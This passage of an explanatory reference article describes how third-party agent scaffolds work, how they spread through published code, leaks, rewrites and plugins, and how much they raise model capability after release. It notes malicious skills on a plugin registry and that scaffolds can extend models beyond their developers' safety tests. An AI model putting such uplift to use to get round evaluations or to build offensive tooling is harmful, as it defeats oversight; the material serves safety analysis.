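# Third-party agent scaffolds: how they spread, what they add to released AI models, and what developers can do

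## What a scaffold is and who builds one

A scaffold, also called a *harness*, is the software around a language model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. A model and a scaffold together make an agent, a system that can carry out a task over many steps, such as repairing a program or researching a question on the web. The company that trained a model often writes a scaffold for it, but others can write them too. These third-party scaffolds matter for AI safety because they can make a released model more capable after its developer has finished testing it, without changing the model itself.

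### The loop

A language model on its own takes in text and puts out text. It is also stateless, meaning that it keeps nothing from one call to the next (Grootendorst, 2026, *A Visual Guide to Agent Harnesses*). A bare model can therefore write a plausible fix for a faulty program, but it cannot open the file, run the fix or find out that the fix failed. This format is poorly suited to tasks with several subtasks, tasks that call for trial and error, and tasks long enough to need stored memories (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*).

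A scaffold gets round this with a loop. It sends text to the model, looks in the output for a request to do something, does it, and sends the outcome back along with everything that went before. In outline:

```
context = instructions + tool definitions + memory + task
repeat:
    output = model(context)
    append output to context
    if output contains no tool request:
        return output                      # finished
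    for each tool request in output:
        result = run(tool, arguments)      # or a refusal message
        append result to context
    if passes or spending exceed the limit:
        stop
    if context is nearly full:
        context = compact(context)
```

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the same cycle at the core of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

Anthropic's *agent loop* documentation traces one small job through the loop. A user asks for a fix to the failing tests in a source file called auth.ts. The scaffold puts that request into the context, along with its standing instructions and the list of tools, and calls Anthropic's model Claude. The first output is a request to run the project's test command. The scaffold runs it and appends the result, which shows three failures. The second output requests the source file and the test file, and the scaffold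 adds their contents to the context. The third contains an edit to the source file and a request to run the tests again. The scaffold carries out both, and all three tests pass. The fourth output is a sentence reporting the fix, with no tool request, so the loop ends. A cap of two passes would have stopped the run before the edit.

Claude's weights, the numbers that training produced, stayed the same throughout. Only the model's input text changed from call to call, and the scaffold carried out every action.

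*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) writes the division as A = ⟨M, H⟩, where A is the agent, M the model and H the harness. It splits H into six jobs: turning the state of the world into text the model can use, choosing what enters the context, running the loop, carrying out actions, storing files and history, and checking the work. M can also stand for several models, which may come from more than one company, and the scaffold then has to pick one for each step.

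### The parts that builders add

The list of tools in the context is text. Each definition contains the tool's name, a description in plain English and the arguments the tool accepts. Bolin shows the definition of Codex's shell tool, which runs a command on the user's machine and takes the command, a working directory and a time limit as arguments. To use a tool, the model outputs its name and arguments, and the scaffold runs the matching function.

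A single general tool can let a model do many things. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* says that Claude, with access to the terminal, can run any command the user could. Tools can also control physical equipment. Davidson and colleagues describe a 2023 system that connected GPT-4 to a liquid-handling robot and synthesised several substances. The scaffold also enforces permissions. If the user's settings forbid a tool call, the scaffold returns a refusal message instead of a result, and the model typically tries another approach.

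Every tool result lengthens the context, and a model can process only so many tokens (words or pieces of words) in one call. Engineers call this limit the context window. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* reports that even before the limit, models recall information less accurately as the context grows. Compaction helps with both problems by replacing the conversation with a summary. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, does this when the window is nearly full. It has the model write a summary that keeps design decisions and unsolved bugs and drops redundant tool output, then continues with that summary and the five files it opened most recently. But the summary may omit an instruction from the start of the session.

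Memory files make up for some of that loss, and for the complete loss when a session ends. Claude Code includes the user's standing instructions, kept in a file called CLAUDE.md, in every request. At the start of each session, it also loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of MEMORY.md, which holds notes the model writes. When Claude played the video game Pokémon, it used notes of this kind to keep count over thousands of game steps and to continue playing after each context reset.

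A written skill is a text file of instructions for one kind of job. The scaffold shows the model a short description of each skill and loads the full text only when the skill is used, so a large collection takes up little of the model's context. Anthropic's *Getting started with loops* suggests writing a skill that explains how to verify a change to a user interface, with measurable checks where possible. Models can also write skills. Voyager, a 2023 agent for the game Minecraft, wrote code for particular actions, saved it to a library, and built complicated actions out of simpler ones.

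Sub-agents are additional copies of the loop. The main agent gives a sub-agent a subtask, which it works on in its own context window. The sub-agent may use tens of thousands of tokens in a search, then return a summary of perhaps 1,000 to 2,000 tokens to the main agent.

Scaffolds can also use more computation on a single question. A model's output varies from run to run, so a scaffold can collect many answers and choose among them. With majority voting, it submits the most common answer. For programming problems, it can filter more strictly by running each candidate program against example tests and discarding the ones that fail. DeepMind's AlphaCode did this with thousands of candidates per problem.

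A scaffold with self-checking feeds a judgment of the model's work back into the loop. The Reflexion agent of 2023 told GPT-4 the outcome of its last attempt, asked it what it could have done better, and added its answer to the next prompt. Willison, in *Building effective agents*, describes a variant in which one model checks another's work. How well this works depends heavily on where the judgment comes from. Guo and colleagues note that models have limited ability to verify the results of long tasks. Coding agents can run tests, which give a fairly strong signal, but web and desktop tasks often have no check that is as clear.

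Builders mix these parts freely. Rombaut's *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of the source code of thirteen open-source coding agents, found that the agents combine a few basic loops, such as plan-then-execute, generate-test-repair and tree search, and that their designs differ by degree rather than falling into distinct types. Grootendorst compared the code of four open-source scaffolds and concluded that the same model inside each makes "four completely different agents". That judgement is about their design and features, so it doesn't show how much their performance differs.

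### Scaffolding and fine-tuning

Scaffolding is one of five kinds of post-training enhancement that Davidson and colleagues distinguish, a post-training enhancement being any technique that improves a model after its main training. Tool enhancements teach a model to use something new, like a web browser. Prompting enhancements change the input text. Scaffolding enhancements are programs that structure the model's reasoning and the flow of information between copies of it. Solution choice means generating several answers and picking one. Data enhancements produce better material for fine-tuning, which is further training that changes the weights. To compare the benefits, the paper converts each into a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match it. Its estimates of cost, for one example of each kind, are these:

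| Kind | Example | One-time compute, as a share of original training | Cost of running the model, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer, fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | about 0.1% | 1 |
| Prompting | Chain of thought: examples that lead the model to reason step by step | none | up to 10 |
| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent that searches a tree of possible actions | none | about 80 |
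| Solution choice | A fine-tuned verifier that rates 100 candidate answers | about 0.05% | 200 |
| Data | A small model fine-tuned on a larger model's explanations | about 2.5% | 1 |

The figure of 80 is a count of model calls. On a set of programming problems, LATS samples five options at each level of the tree, up to eight levels deep. It calls the model twice for each option, once to propose it and once to reflect on it, for a maximum of 5 × 8 × 2 = 80 calls.

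The paper acknowledges that its categories overlap, and the word *scaffold* now covers more than its third row. A scaffold today usually contains prompts and tools, and sometimes solution choice. Tools have changed the most since 2023. Toolformer had to be fine-tuned before it could use a calculator. Laboratories increasingly train tool use into their models, as Guo and colleagues describe, so an outsider can often add a tool to such a model just by writing a definition for it.

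Fine-tuning alters the weights, so it requires either a copy of them or a service through which the developer runs the training for a customer. It typically takes under 1 per cent of the compute used in the original training run, and sometimes under 0.01 per cent. For GPT-4, whose training compute cost an estimated $50 million, those shares come to $500,000 and $5,000. Scaffolding requires neither a training run nor the weights, only a way to send the model text and get text back. Apart from the builder's labour, the cost is for inference, the computation of running the model, and it recurs with every task.

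Long loops raise that cost because the model reprocesses the whole context on every pass. If each pass adds *k* tokens, then *n* passes send *k*(1 + 2 + … + *n*) = *kn*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens in total. At 1,000 tokens a pass, a run of 100 passes ends with a context of 100,000 tokens but has sent about 5 million. Bolin explains that caching reuses earlier computation for the unchanged start of the prompt, so the cost of running the model grows roughly in proportion to the length of the conversation.

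Such costs are a burden for a company that serves millions of requests, but they matter much less to someone who wants a single result. Davidson and colleagues conclude that a far wider range of people can extend a frontier model this way than could train one.

### Who builds them

Policy writers call the organisation that trained a model the upstream developer. A downstream developer is anyone else who modifies the model or builds a system on it. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) counts a scaffold as a modification to a model's "externals" and excludes people who use a model as it comes. The boundary is unclear because the paper also lists prompting as a modification, so a user who writes a long skill file is arguably a downstream developer.

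What a downstream developer can do with a model depends on how the upstream developer released it. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run it on their own machines, and fine-tune or scaffold it with little oversight from the upstream developer. Outsiders can reach a hosted model only through a service that the upstream developer controls, but they can still scaffold it.

Laboratories write scaffolds for their own models, called native scaffolds, such as Claude Code and Codex. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, covers four native scaffolds. Start-ups built the coding agent Devin and the general-purpose agent Manus. Academics devised many of the early designs, including Reflexion and LATS. AutoGPT, an early agent built on GPT-4, came from a developer who published under the name Significant Gravitas. A hobbyist can build a scaffold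 with little code. TinyAgent, which Grootendorst and a co-author wrote for teaching, turns a local copy of the model Gemma 4 into an agent with memory, planning and sub-agents in around 600 lines of Python. Williams and colleagues also count malicious actors among the builders, since they may set out to increase the risk from a model.

Nobody has a good count of these people. Williams and colleagues estimate that there are thousands of downstream developers. They cite the more than 900,000 models on the sharing platform Hugging Face, many of which appear to be modified versions of others. They also cite Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which grew from over 1,000 organisations to over 18,000 during 2023. Neither figure includes scaffolds, which can be kept on a private machine and not listed in any register.

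After an upstream developer tests and releases a model, people use it inside a great deal of other software, much of it written by third parties. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, found that nearly all of them depend on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models. Only four of the 30 came with safety evaluations specific to the agent. Other makers may have run tests without publishing them, but small projects probably disclose less than the prominent products in the survey. As Williams and colleagues argue, the upstream developer is unlikely to foresee every modification. The downstream developer may know too little about the underlying model to recognise how a modification has changed it. A safety test therefore gives direct evidence about a model only in the scaffolds that the testers tried, and other people can keep writing new scaffolds for as long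 as the model is in use.

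## How a published scaffold spreads

Most people who run a scaffold did not write it. Some install the code its author published. Others use a version that someone rebuilt from a description or leaked code. Many also add plugins and skills written by strangers.

### Installing published code

A developer can share a scaffold by putting its source code on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, where anyone can download it. AutoGPT spread this way in 2023. Its developer published the code at the end of March, and users ran it with their own paid access to OpenAI's service. OpenAI had already tested GPT-4, the model AutoGPT used, and had released it about two weeks earlier.

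The Chinese AI company DeepSeek published its own scaffold, DeepSeek Harness, on 13 August 2026. A single command downloads and starts the program on any computer with Node.js, a free tool for running JavaScript. A second command copies the full source code. The MIT licence lets anyone use, change, share or sell the code as long as they keep the copyright notice.

The software is free, so the user pays only for the model. i-SCOOP's *DeepSeek Harness turns every part of an agent runtime* reports that one coding project, a live tracker for the International Space Station, used about 20 million tokens in 35 minutes, of which about 240,000 were output. Early testers found that 95 to 100 per cent of their input came from the cache, which DeepSeek bills at a thirtieth of the normal rate. The newsletter issue *GLM-5.3’s Exploits, AI Models and Hardware Speed Up, DeepSeek’s New Agent Harness* lists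 the peak prices of DeepSeek's V4-Pro model as $1.32 per million tokens of new input, $0.044 for cached input and $3.96 for output. At those rates, the tracker would have cost roughly $2 to $3.

DeepSeek built the harness alongside its own models, but users can switch it to another company's model by changing a line in a settings file. According to i-SCOOP, it comes with connections to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and to the cloud services of Amazon and Microsoft, and users can add a connection to a model on their own machine. The same program is therefore a native scaffold for DeepSeek's models and a third-party scaffold for Claude or GPT. It can also hand subtasks to Claude Code or Codex if the user has installed them and turned that option on. DeepSeek's models can also run in another company's scaffold. DeepSeek's service accepts requests in OpenAI's format, so users can run OpenAI's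 Codex on a DeepSeek model after running a setup script. These connections make the combinations possible, but a scaffold may not work equally well with every model.

News of the release spread quickly. GitHub users can star a project, which bookmarks it publicly. Star History (2026), a site that charts these stars, counted 74,578 for DeepSeek Harness on its first day, the largest one-day gain of any GitHub project. OpenClaw, an AI assistant that people run on their own computers, held the previous record for the fastest rise to 200,000 stars. It started far more slowly, with 19 stars on its first day in November 2025 and 232 after a week, then went viral in late January 2026 and gained 150,000 stars in 24 days.

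| Stars | DeepSeek Harness | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 1 day | 64 days |
| 100,000 | 2 days | 67 days |
| 150,000 | 5 days | 72 days |
| 200,000 | 15 days | 88 days |

Before 2026, only three software projects had reached 200,000 stars: the Linux kernel and the web-programming tools React and Vue. Each took about a decade or longer. Four AI agent projects passed that mark between February and August 2026. AutoGPT was not among them, although it had been public for more than three years.

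### How many people use them

Stars are better evidence of how many programmers have heard of a scaffold than of how many run it. Giving a star takes one click and doesn't require installing the program, and people usually leave the star in place after they lose interest. The abstract of *ClawdPwned*, a research paper on malicious add-ons for OpenClaw, cites more than 141,000 stars but only "thousands of users".

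Downloads are a closer measure of use than stars, and the two can differ widely. Amplifying's *DeepSeek Harness*, a profile in an index of 47 coding agents, reported that the harness had 277,376 stars in November 2026, 15.7 per cent of all the stars in the index. The harness had about 827,000 downloads a week from npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages, but this was only 1.4 per cent of the npm downloads in the index.

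The npm figure leaves out other ways of installing the program, such as the desktop version available since 29 September. It also leaves out the copies a company distributes to its staff after downloading the package once. But one person may download the package on several machines, and automated systems that rebuild software may download it again at every build. Nobody can therefore tell from the download count alone whether it is higher or lower than the number of users.

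DeepSeek has released figures on actual use. Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Harness Releases DAU Data for First Time, Topping 1.5 Million* (2026) reports them as follows:

| Week ending | Daily users on DeepSeek's own service |
|---|---|
| 30 September | 271,000 |
| 7 October | 429,000 |
| 4 November | 1,540,000 |

The number rose nearly sixfold in the five weeks after the desktop release. DeepSeek also reported that users consumed around 92 trillion tokens a day, or about 60 million per daily user. A few very heavy users may account for much of that average, but people who installed the program out of curiosity and left it idle would not use tokens on this scale.

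These are the company's own numbers, and Amplifying notes that nobody has independently audited them. Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek’s AI Agent Platform Hits 1.54 Million Daily Users* (2026) explains that DeepSeek counts users who connect to its own servers. The total would therefore leave out anyone who runs the harness only on Claude, on GPT or on a model stored at home. As a result, the best available evidence of use mostly concerns DeepSeek's scaffold on DeepSeek's models, and the public doesn't know how often people attach it to other companies' models. Anthropic and OpenAI can see the requests that reach their own services, but no company can see requests to a model on a private machine.

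Outsiders cannot easily estimate how much DeepSeek Harness is used by looking for code it has produced. Some coding agents leave a signature on the code they publish, but DeepSeek Harness works under the developer's own name. Amplifying could not attribute any public output to it and cautions that this is not evidence of low usage.

### Rebuilding from a description

Even if a company keeps its scaffold's code private, a skilled team may be able to build something similar from seeing what the product does. In February 2025 OpenAI released deep research, an agent that searches the web, reads what it finds and writes a long report. A team at Hugging Face gave itself 24 hours to reproduce the agent and publish the result.

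Hugging Face called its version open-Deep-Research. It could browse the web, scroll and search through pages, download and edit files, and run calculations on data. The team had no access to OpenAI's code, so it copied the product's functions but designed its own way to provide them. It had the model write its actions as short programs instead of in JSON, a structured text format that many agents use. The Decoder's *Hugging Face works to replicate OpenAI's Deep Research capabilities* reports that this cut the number of steps by about 30 per cent.

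GAIA is a test whose questions are hard for a language model without tools. The newsletter article *Agents Go Deep* reports that OpenAI's agent answered 67.36 per cent of them correctly, while the copy, the product of a day's work, answered 55.15 per cent, about four-fifths of the original's score. The copy's makers described it as the best open entry, though it trailed the best earlier result of 63.64 per cent.

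The two agents used different models, so the 12-point gap doesn't measure the quality of the copied scaffold. Hugging Face ran its agent on o1, a model that OpenAI already sold, and did not try to reproduce the training behind OpenAI's agent. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's powerful 'Deep Research' upgrade got an open source replica* gives a score of 9.7 per cent for GPT-4 Turbo without a scaffold. But GPT-4 Turbo was older than o1, so the difference between 9.7 and 55.15 reflects both the newer model and the scaffold.

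The team could work quickly in part because the idea was not new. Google had released a product with the same name and a similar purpose two months before OpenAI. An open-source project called gpt-researcher had offered agent-based web research since 2023, well before either company. Scaffold designs pass between hobbyists and laboratories in both directions.

A scaffold is easier to rebuild from a published paper than from a product, because the paper usually describes the method and often includes the prompts. Reflexion, a self-checking agent, is simple enough that a programmer who knows its central idea can write a basic version in an afternoon.

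### From a leak to a rewrite

On 31 March 2026 Anthropic published the source code of Claude Code by mistake. A routine update on npm included a debugging file that pointed to an archive on Anthropic's cloud storage. Axios reported in *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) that the archive held nearly 2,000 files and 500,000 lines of code. The researcher Chaofan Shou noticed the file, and within hours other people had put copies of the code on GitHub.

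An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that the leak resulted from human error in packaging the release and exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. The archive did not contain the model's weights, so anyone who copied the scaffold still needed access to Claude or another model to use it.

Part of the design was already public. Claude Code's source had also leaked just over a year earlier, and outside developers had worked out parts of the program from the version that Anthropic distributes. Anthropic's own documentation describes Claude Code's memory files and its method of compaction. The new leak added engineering detail. *Inside Claude Code*, another newsletter article, describes more than 40 tools, each with its own permission check, and a three-stage compaction process. Claude Code first shortens old tool results. As the conversation approaches the context limit, it has the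 model write a structured summary of up to 20,000 tokens. If it still needs space, it compresses the whole conversation, then restores recently used files, at no more than 5,000 tokens each, along with current plans and relevant skills. The leak gave outsiders the numbers Anthropic uses, though they could have found workable ones through trial and error.

The archive also contained features that Anthropic had built but not yet released. In one, Claude reviews its latest session for possible improvements and carries the lessons into later conversations. In another, an assistant keeps working in the background while the user is away. Competitors could begin copying these features before Anthropic released them.

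Anthropic responded with a takedown request under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law that pushes websites to remove material quickly when a copyright owner complains. According to Jenkins (2026), in *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*, GitHub disabled about 8,100 repositories (project folders), many of which were legitimate copies of a different repository that Anthropic had made public. Within hours, Anthropic narrowed its request to one repository and 96 forks, which are copies that other users keep under their own accounts.

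It is very unlikely that Anthropic sent a separate takedown request for each of the 8,100 repositories, although some accounts, including heise online's *Claude Code Leak*, say it did. Jenkins cites GitHub's figures for 2025, when 2,661 notices affected 47,288 repositories. With one notice per repository, Anthropic would have sent about three times as many notices over this leak as GitHub received from everyone that year.

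The takedown did not remove the rewrites. On the night of the leak, a Korean developer, Sigrid Jin, used OpenAI's coding agent Codex to rewrite the core of Claude Code in another programming language, Python, and published the result as Claw-Code. The Wall Street Journal, in a passage quoted on Slashdot, reported that a programmer had used AI to rewrite the tool's functions to keep the information available without risking a takedown. When Jenkins wrote about Claw-Code a month later, it was still online and had about 100,000 stars.

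Jin rewrote only the core architecture, not all 500,000 lines, and the popularity of the result doesn't show that it performs as well as the original. The speed of the rewrite is more significant. A program the size of the original would once have taken a team of engineers months, but Jin produced a version of its core overnight with a commercial coding agent, itself a scaffolded model.

### Plugins and skills

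People can also share part of a scaffold, such as a skill file or a plugin (a component that adds a function to an existing program). Someone who has worked out how to get a model through a particular task can publish the method in a file, and everyone who installs the file then has the method.

OpenClaw has a public registry of skills called ClawHub. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes these skills as packages built around text instructions, with broad access to the user's machine. DeepSeek Harness goes further by making its tools, storage, model connection and the loop itself plugins, so a user can replace any of them without editing DeepSeek's code. DeepSeek has told outside programmers to build plugins and does not accept their changes to the core program. It describes its code as "an idea, an official showcase, and a source of inspiration".

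A plugin can be very small. Rotifer says that the harness loads only two lines of configuration and four skill files from its plugin for DeepSeek Harness. The two lines switch on components that DeepSeek already supplies, and the skill files hold the instructions. By DeepSeek's count, outsiders had made about 35,000 plugins by early November 2026, an average of more than 400 a day since the release. DeepSeek also reported that about 60 per cent of users had made or installed at least one. The total does not show how many of the plugins work well or are near-copies of one another. DeepSeek plans an official marketplace where developers can publish plugins.

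Some of these pieces can move between scaffolds, so a user who switches can keep much of their earlier work. i-SCOOP reports that DeepSeek Harness reads Claude Code's CLAUDE.md file and AGENTS.md, a similar file that other agents use, and can run certain add-ons written for Claude Code or Codex. It also supports the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to AI models, so a tool built to that standard for one scaffold can work with another.

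Users who install a stranger's skill risk installing malware. Tom's Hardware's *Malicious OpenClaw ‘skill’ targets crypto users on ClawHub* describes at least 14 malicious skills that appeared between 27 and 29 January 2026. They posed as cryptocurrency trading tools and tried to install malware. ClawHub then began to scan skills and block the ones it flagged. Unit 42 studied the registry from February to May and found five malicious skills that had got past the scans. OpenClaw deleted them and banned the accounts behind them.

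The operator of a registry has some control over what spreads through it, but ClawHub's scans look for skills that attack the person who installs them. A search for hidden malware might not flag a skill that makes an agent better at breaking into other people's computers, because that skill could work exactly as its user wants. Deleting a skill from the registry also doesn't remove the copies people have already installed, and those copies are text files that are easy to share.

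### Why an author cannot take a scaffold back

If DeepSeek decided that its harness was dangerous and deleted it from GitHub, everyone who had downloaded the code would still have it, and the MIT licence has no clause for withdrawing the permission it gives. Some copies are also online, including a complete copy of the repository in one GitHub user's account, with a history of 12,293 changes and no stars. Measuring the harness's spread by the stars on the original repository would miss this copy.

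To have copies of a scaffold deleted, the copyright owner first has to find them. GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Takedown Notice* warns that disabling a repository does not automatically disable its forks, so the owner has to identify them. A notice to GitHub cannot remove copies on private disks, and the owner would have to contact other websites separately.

Removing every copy of a scaffold's code would still leave others free to use its method. The Ninth Circuit's *17.4 Copyright—Subject Matter—Ideas and Expression*, a model instruction for juries in US federal courts, limits copyright to the way an author expresses an idea and excludes procedures, processes, systems and methods of operation. Anthropic can object to a copy of its code for compacting a conversation, but copyright gives it no claim over the method of shortening tool results first and summarising later. A patent can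 cover a method, but an inventor has to publish the method to get one.

A rewrite like Claw-Code falls between these cases. Translating someone's code into another programming language can infringe their copyright, even when no line of the original remains. Companies that wanted to imitate a program lawfully have therefore had one group of engineers study the original and describe what it does, and another group write new code from that description alone. It is unclear whether a coding agent can meet the same standard if it both reads the old program and writes the new one. Jenkins thinks Claw-Code probably counts as a derivative work, which would ordinarily require Anthropic's permission. Claw-Code's makers reply that independent audits found none of Anthropic's proprietary code in it.

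Anthropic's claim also has a weakness, because Claude reportedly wrote around 90 per cent of Claude Code, and US courts have refused copyright to works that an AI made without a human author. Anthropic could answer that its engineers directed the work and used Claude as a tool. As of Jenkins's article, no court had ruled on either question. A ruling against Claw-Code would come long after people had downloaded it, and would not stop anyone from writing a new version from a description of the design.

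Such a description can be very short. The outline of an agent loop earlier in this reference is 13 lines long, and all of TinyAgent is around 600. A programmer who has read how Claude Code compacts a conversation could rebuild the process from memory, or explain it to a coding agent and have the agent write it. Much of a large commercial scaffold is harder to reproduce, because thousands of small decisions go into its interface, permissions and error handling. Someone who only wants a more capable agent for one kind of task may not need most of that. Secrecy can slow copying, but the Hugging Face team needed only a day and never saw OpenAI's code.

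## How much a scaffold adds when the model stays the same

Researchers who changed only a model's scaffold have reported gains ranging from nothing measurable to about 80 percentage points. Much of that spread comes from what they compared the scaffold with, because the same scaffold can show a large gain over a bare model but little over another competent scaffold.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson and colleagues use the compute-equivalent gain because scores on different tests are hard to compare: a rise of five points may take far more ability on one test than on another. The calculation has four steps:

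1. Take a model trained with compute *C* and measure its score *p* without the enhancement.
2. Give that model the enhancement and measure its new score *q*.
3. Estimate *C′*, the compute it would take to train a model that scores *q* without the enhancement.
4. Divide *C′* by *C*.

If a scaffold raises a model's score to that of a bare model trained with five times the compute, then *C′*/*C* = 5. The method assumes efficient training, meaning that *C* and *C′* are the smallest amounts of compute that reach those scores.

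Davidson and colleagues used published scores rather than running their own experiments. Those scores rarely include a bare model that scores exactly *q*, so their estimates are often lower bounds. If a small model with the enhancement beats a larger model without it, the gain must exceed the ratio of the larger model's training compute to the smaller model's.

They did this for LATS, the agent that searches a tree of possible actions, on a set of short programming problems called HumanEval. GPT-3.5 with LATS scored higher than GPT-4 with a basic prompt that contained a few solved examples. The exact training compute of the two models is not public, but common estimates are 2 × 10²⁴ operations for GPT-3.5 and 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. That gives

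*C′*/*C* > (2 × 10²⁵) / (2 × 10²⁴) = 10.

The price was up to 80 times as much computation for each problem.

On HotpotQA, a question-answering test, they extrapolated instead. They assumed that a model's score rises by a fixed number of points each time its training compute grows tenfold. With ordinary prompting, GPT-4 scored 15 points more than GPT-3.5, so they took 15 points to be worth a factor of 10. LATS scored 71 and ReAct, a simpler agent, scored 32. The difference is 39 points, so

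*C′*/*C* = 10^(39/15) = 10^2.6 ≈ 400.

The two results are consistent, since 400 is more than 10, but they give very different impressions of the same scaffold. The larger figure is also unreliable, because only two scores fix the slope of the line and the exponent magnifies any error in it. If GPT-4 had led by 20 points instead of 15, the same formula would give about 90, and if it had led by 10, nearly 8,000. If GPT-4 took five times the compute of GPT-3.5 instead of ten, the gain would be about 66. The comparison is also mismatched, because the 39 points separate two agents while the 15 points separate two models without a scaffold.

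Davidson and colleagues call the estimate of 400 very uncertain. The same kind of extrapolation produced very different gains for Minerva, a language model fine-tuned on scientific papers and combined with majority voting. Its gain was 6 on one set of mathematics problems and 1,200,000 on another. They are more confident in their overall finding that most of the enhancements they studied were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute.

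The measure works especially poorly for agents. A bare model cannot run code or browse the web, so for many agent tasks no amount of training would bring it to the score *q*, and *C′* does not exist. Davidson and colleagues therefore give no figure for many of the scaffolds they describe. A high figure can also mean that extra training barely raises the score on a particular test, rather than that the scaffold raises it a lot. The gain may change with the size of the model, and researchers who introduce a method tend to pick tests on which it does well. Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing two agents on the same tasks instead, but they found little data for this in 2023.

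### METR's experiment of 2024

METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, made such a comparison in March 2024. It wanted to estimate roughly how much a model might improve after a safety test, so that testers could leave a suitable margin. It assembled 195 tasks in 12 families. The tasks included repairing a faulty server, building a small web service, breaking into an easy practice machine and answering research questions. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens on a task.

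METR's simplest scaffold had a short prompt and two tools, for running shell commands and Python. In this scaffold, GPT-4 with only pretraining completed 5 per cent of the tasks, and the version OpenAI released in June 2023 completed 30 per cent. That gain came from OpenAI's further training and was about as large as the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold.

METR then kept the June model and worked on the scaffold. It switched to OpenAI's own format for tool calls and added tools for editing files, browsing and viewing images. In the most elaborate version, the model proposed eight possible actions at every step, and a copy of it, fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings, picked the best. Success rose from 30 to 38 per cent, but each figure had a margin of error of 6 points, and the difference was not statistically significant.

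METR took this as tentative evidence that it is hard to make a model dramatically more capable once its developer has trained it well to act as an agent. It cautioned that its results could overstate or understate the possible gains. It had chosen tasks of suitable difficulty for its agents, and for some task families had checked that an agent could do at least one task, which may have exaggerated the gaps between agents. Other developers may find larger gains, since METR tried only a limited set of techniques and could fine-tune only through OpenAI's service. Its tasks also did not focus on dangerous abilities, which OpenAI may have done less to develop, so outsiders may be able to improve those more easily.

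METR also ran the June model in AutoGPT and in an open-source version of ReAct. The model did noticeably worse in both than in the simplest scaffold, so a published scaffold can also make a model less capable.

### Large effects in 2026

By 2026 much more data was available from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which records the accuracy and cost of AI agents on a range of tests. *Just a Wrapper? How Much Do Scaffolds Matter?* (Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, 2026) analysed HAL's results for 18 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek. HAL typically runs a model in two scaffolds on each test, a specialist one written for that test and a generalist one in which the model takes every action by writing Python code.

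In the strongest cases, switching to the specialist scaffold gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the price. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that progress in algorithms cuts the cost of a given level of performance about tenfold each year, so a hundredfold saving equals roughly two years of that progress. The largest differences appeared on CORE-Bench Hard, where Claude models also did exceptionally well in Claude Code.

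Gundlach and colleagues then asked whether the model or the scaffold better predicts an agent's score. They measured scores as the logit of accuracy, log(*a*/(1 − *a*)), which gives more weight to a rise from 94 to 95 per cent than to a rise from 50 to 51. The price of a run and the choice of test together accounted for about 52 per cent of the variation in scores. Adding the identity of the scaffold improved the prediction more than adding the identity of the model, even though the models spanned a range of release dates and were not all similarly capable.

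The result also depends on the baseline. Most of the comparisons measure a specialist scaffold against HAL's generalist one, and Gundlach and colleagues point out that many scaffolds would look far better still against a baseline without tools. The specialist scaffolds may also fit their tests so closely that they would do less well elsewhere. On ScienceAgentBench, a test of scientific programming, the specialist scaffold consistently made models cheaper to run and more accurate, but on GAIA, the specialist scaffold, Hugging Face's open-Deep-Research, helped some models and hurt others.

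Some of the gaps on HAL are large. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites HAL's results on a small set of software repairs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68 per cent of them in a scaffold called SWE-agent and 34 per cent in the generalist scaffold. GPT-5 fell from 46 to 12 per cent with the same switch. Different teams built the two scaffolds, so the gaps don't show which features mattered.

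Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment with three models, three scaffolds and 100 software repairs. Their minimal scaffold did not compress the context, retry failed tool calls or check the model's work. The improved one added compression and retries. The full one also checked each step, looked for repeated actions and could return to an earlier state. The scores, averaged over two runs, were:

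| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Moving from the minimal scaffold to the full one added 8.5 points for GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6, and 13 points for GLM-5.1. Changing the model within one scaffold changed the score by at most 5 points. From these scores, Zhang and colleagues calculate that the scaffold produced 7.8 times as much variance as the model.

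The gains from the full scaffold are informative, but the ratio of 7.8 depends heavily on the study's design. The team chose three models with similar scores on a public leaderboard and built three scaffolds to differ widely. Including a weak model or leaving out the minimal scaffold would have made the ratio smaller. The models' order also changed between scaffolds in six of nine comparisons, but three of those reversals depend on a half-point lead, which is one task in one of the two runs.

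The widest gaps come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The player has to discover the rules and the goal, and the score depends on how few actions that takes. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, launched it in March 2026. Frontier models scored under 1 per cent at the time, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores for one model in two setups. The standard setup is the same for every company's models, and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted setup, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one call to the next and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts:

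| Reasoning effort | Score, standard setup | Score, adapted setup | Approximate cost, standard | Approximate cost, adapted |
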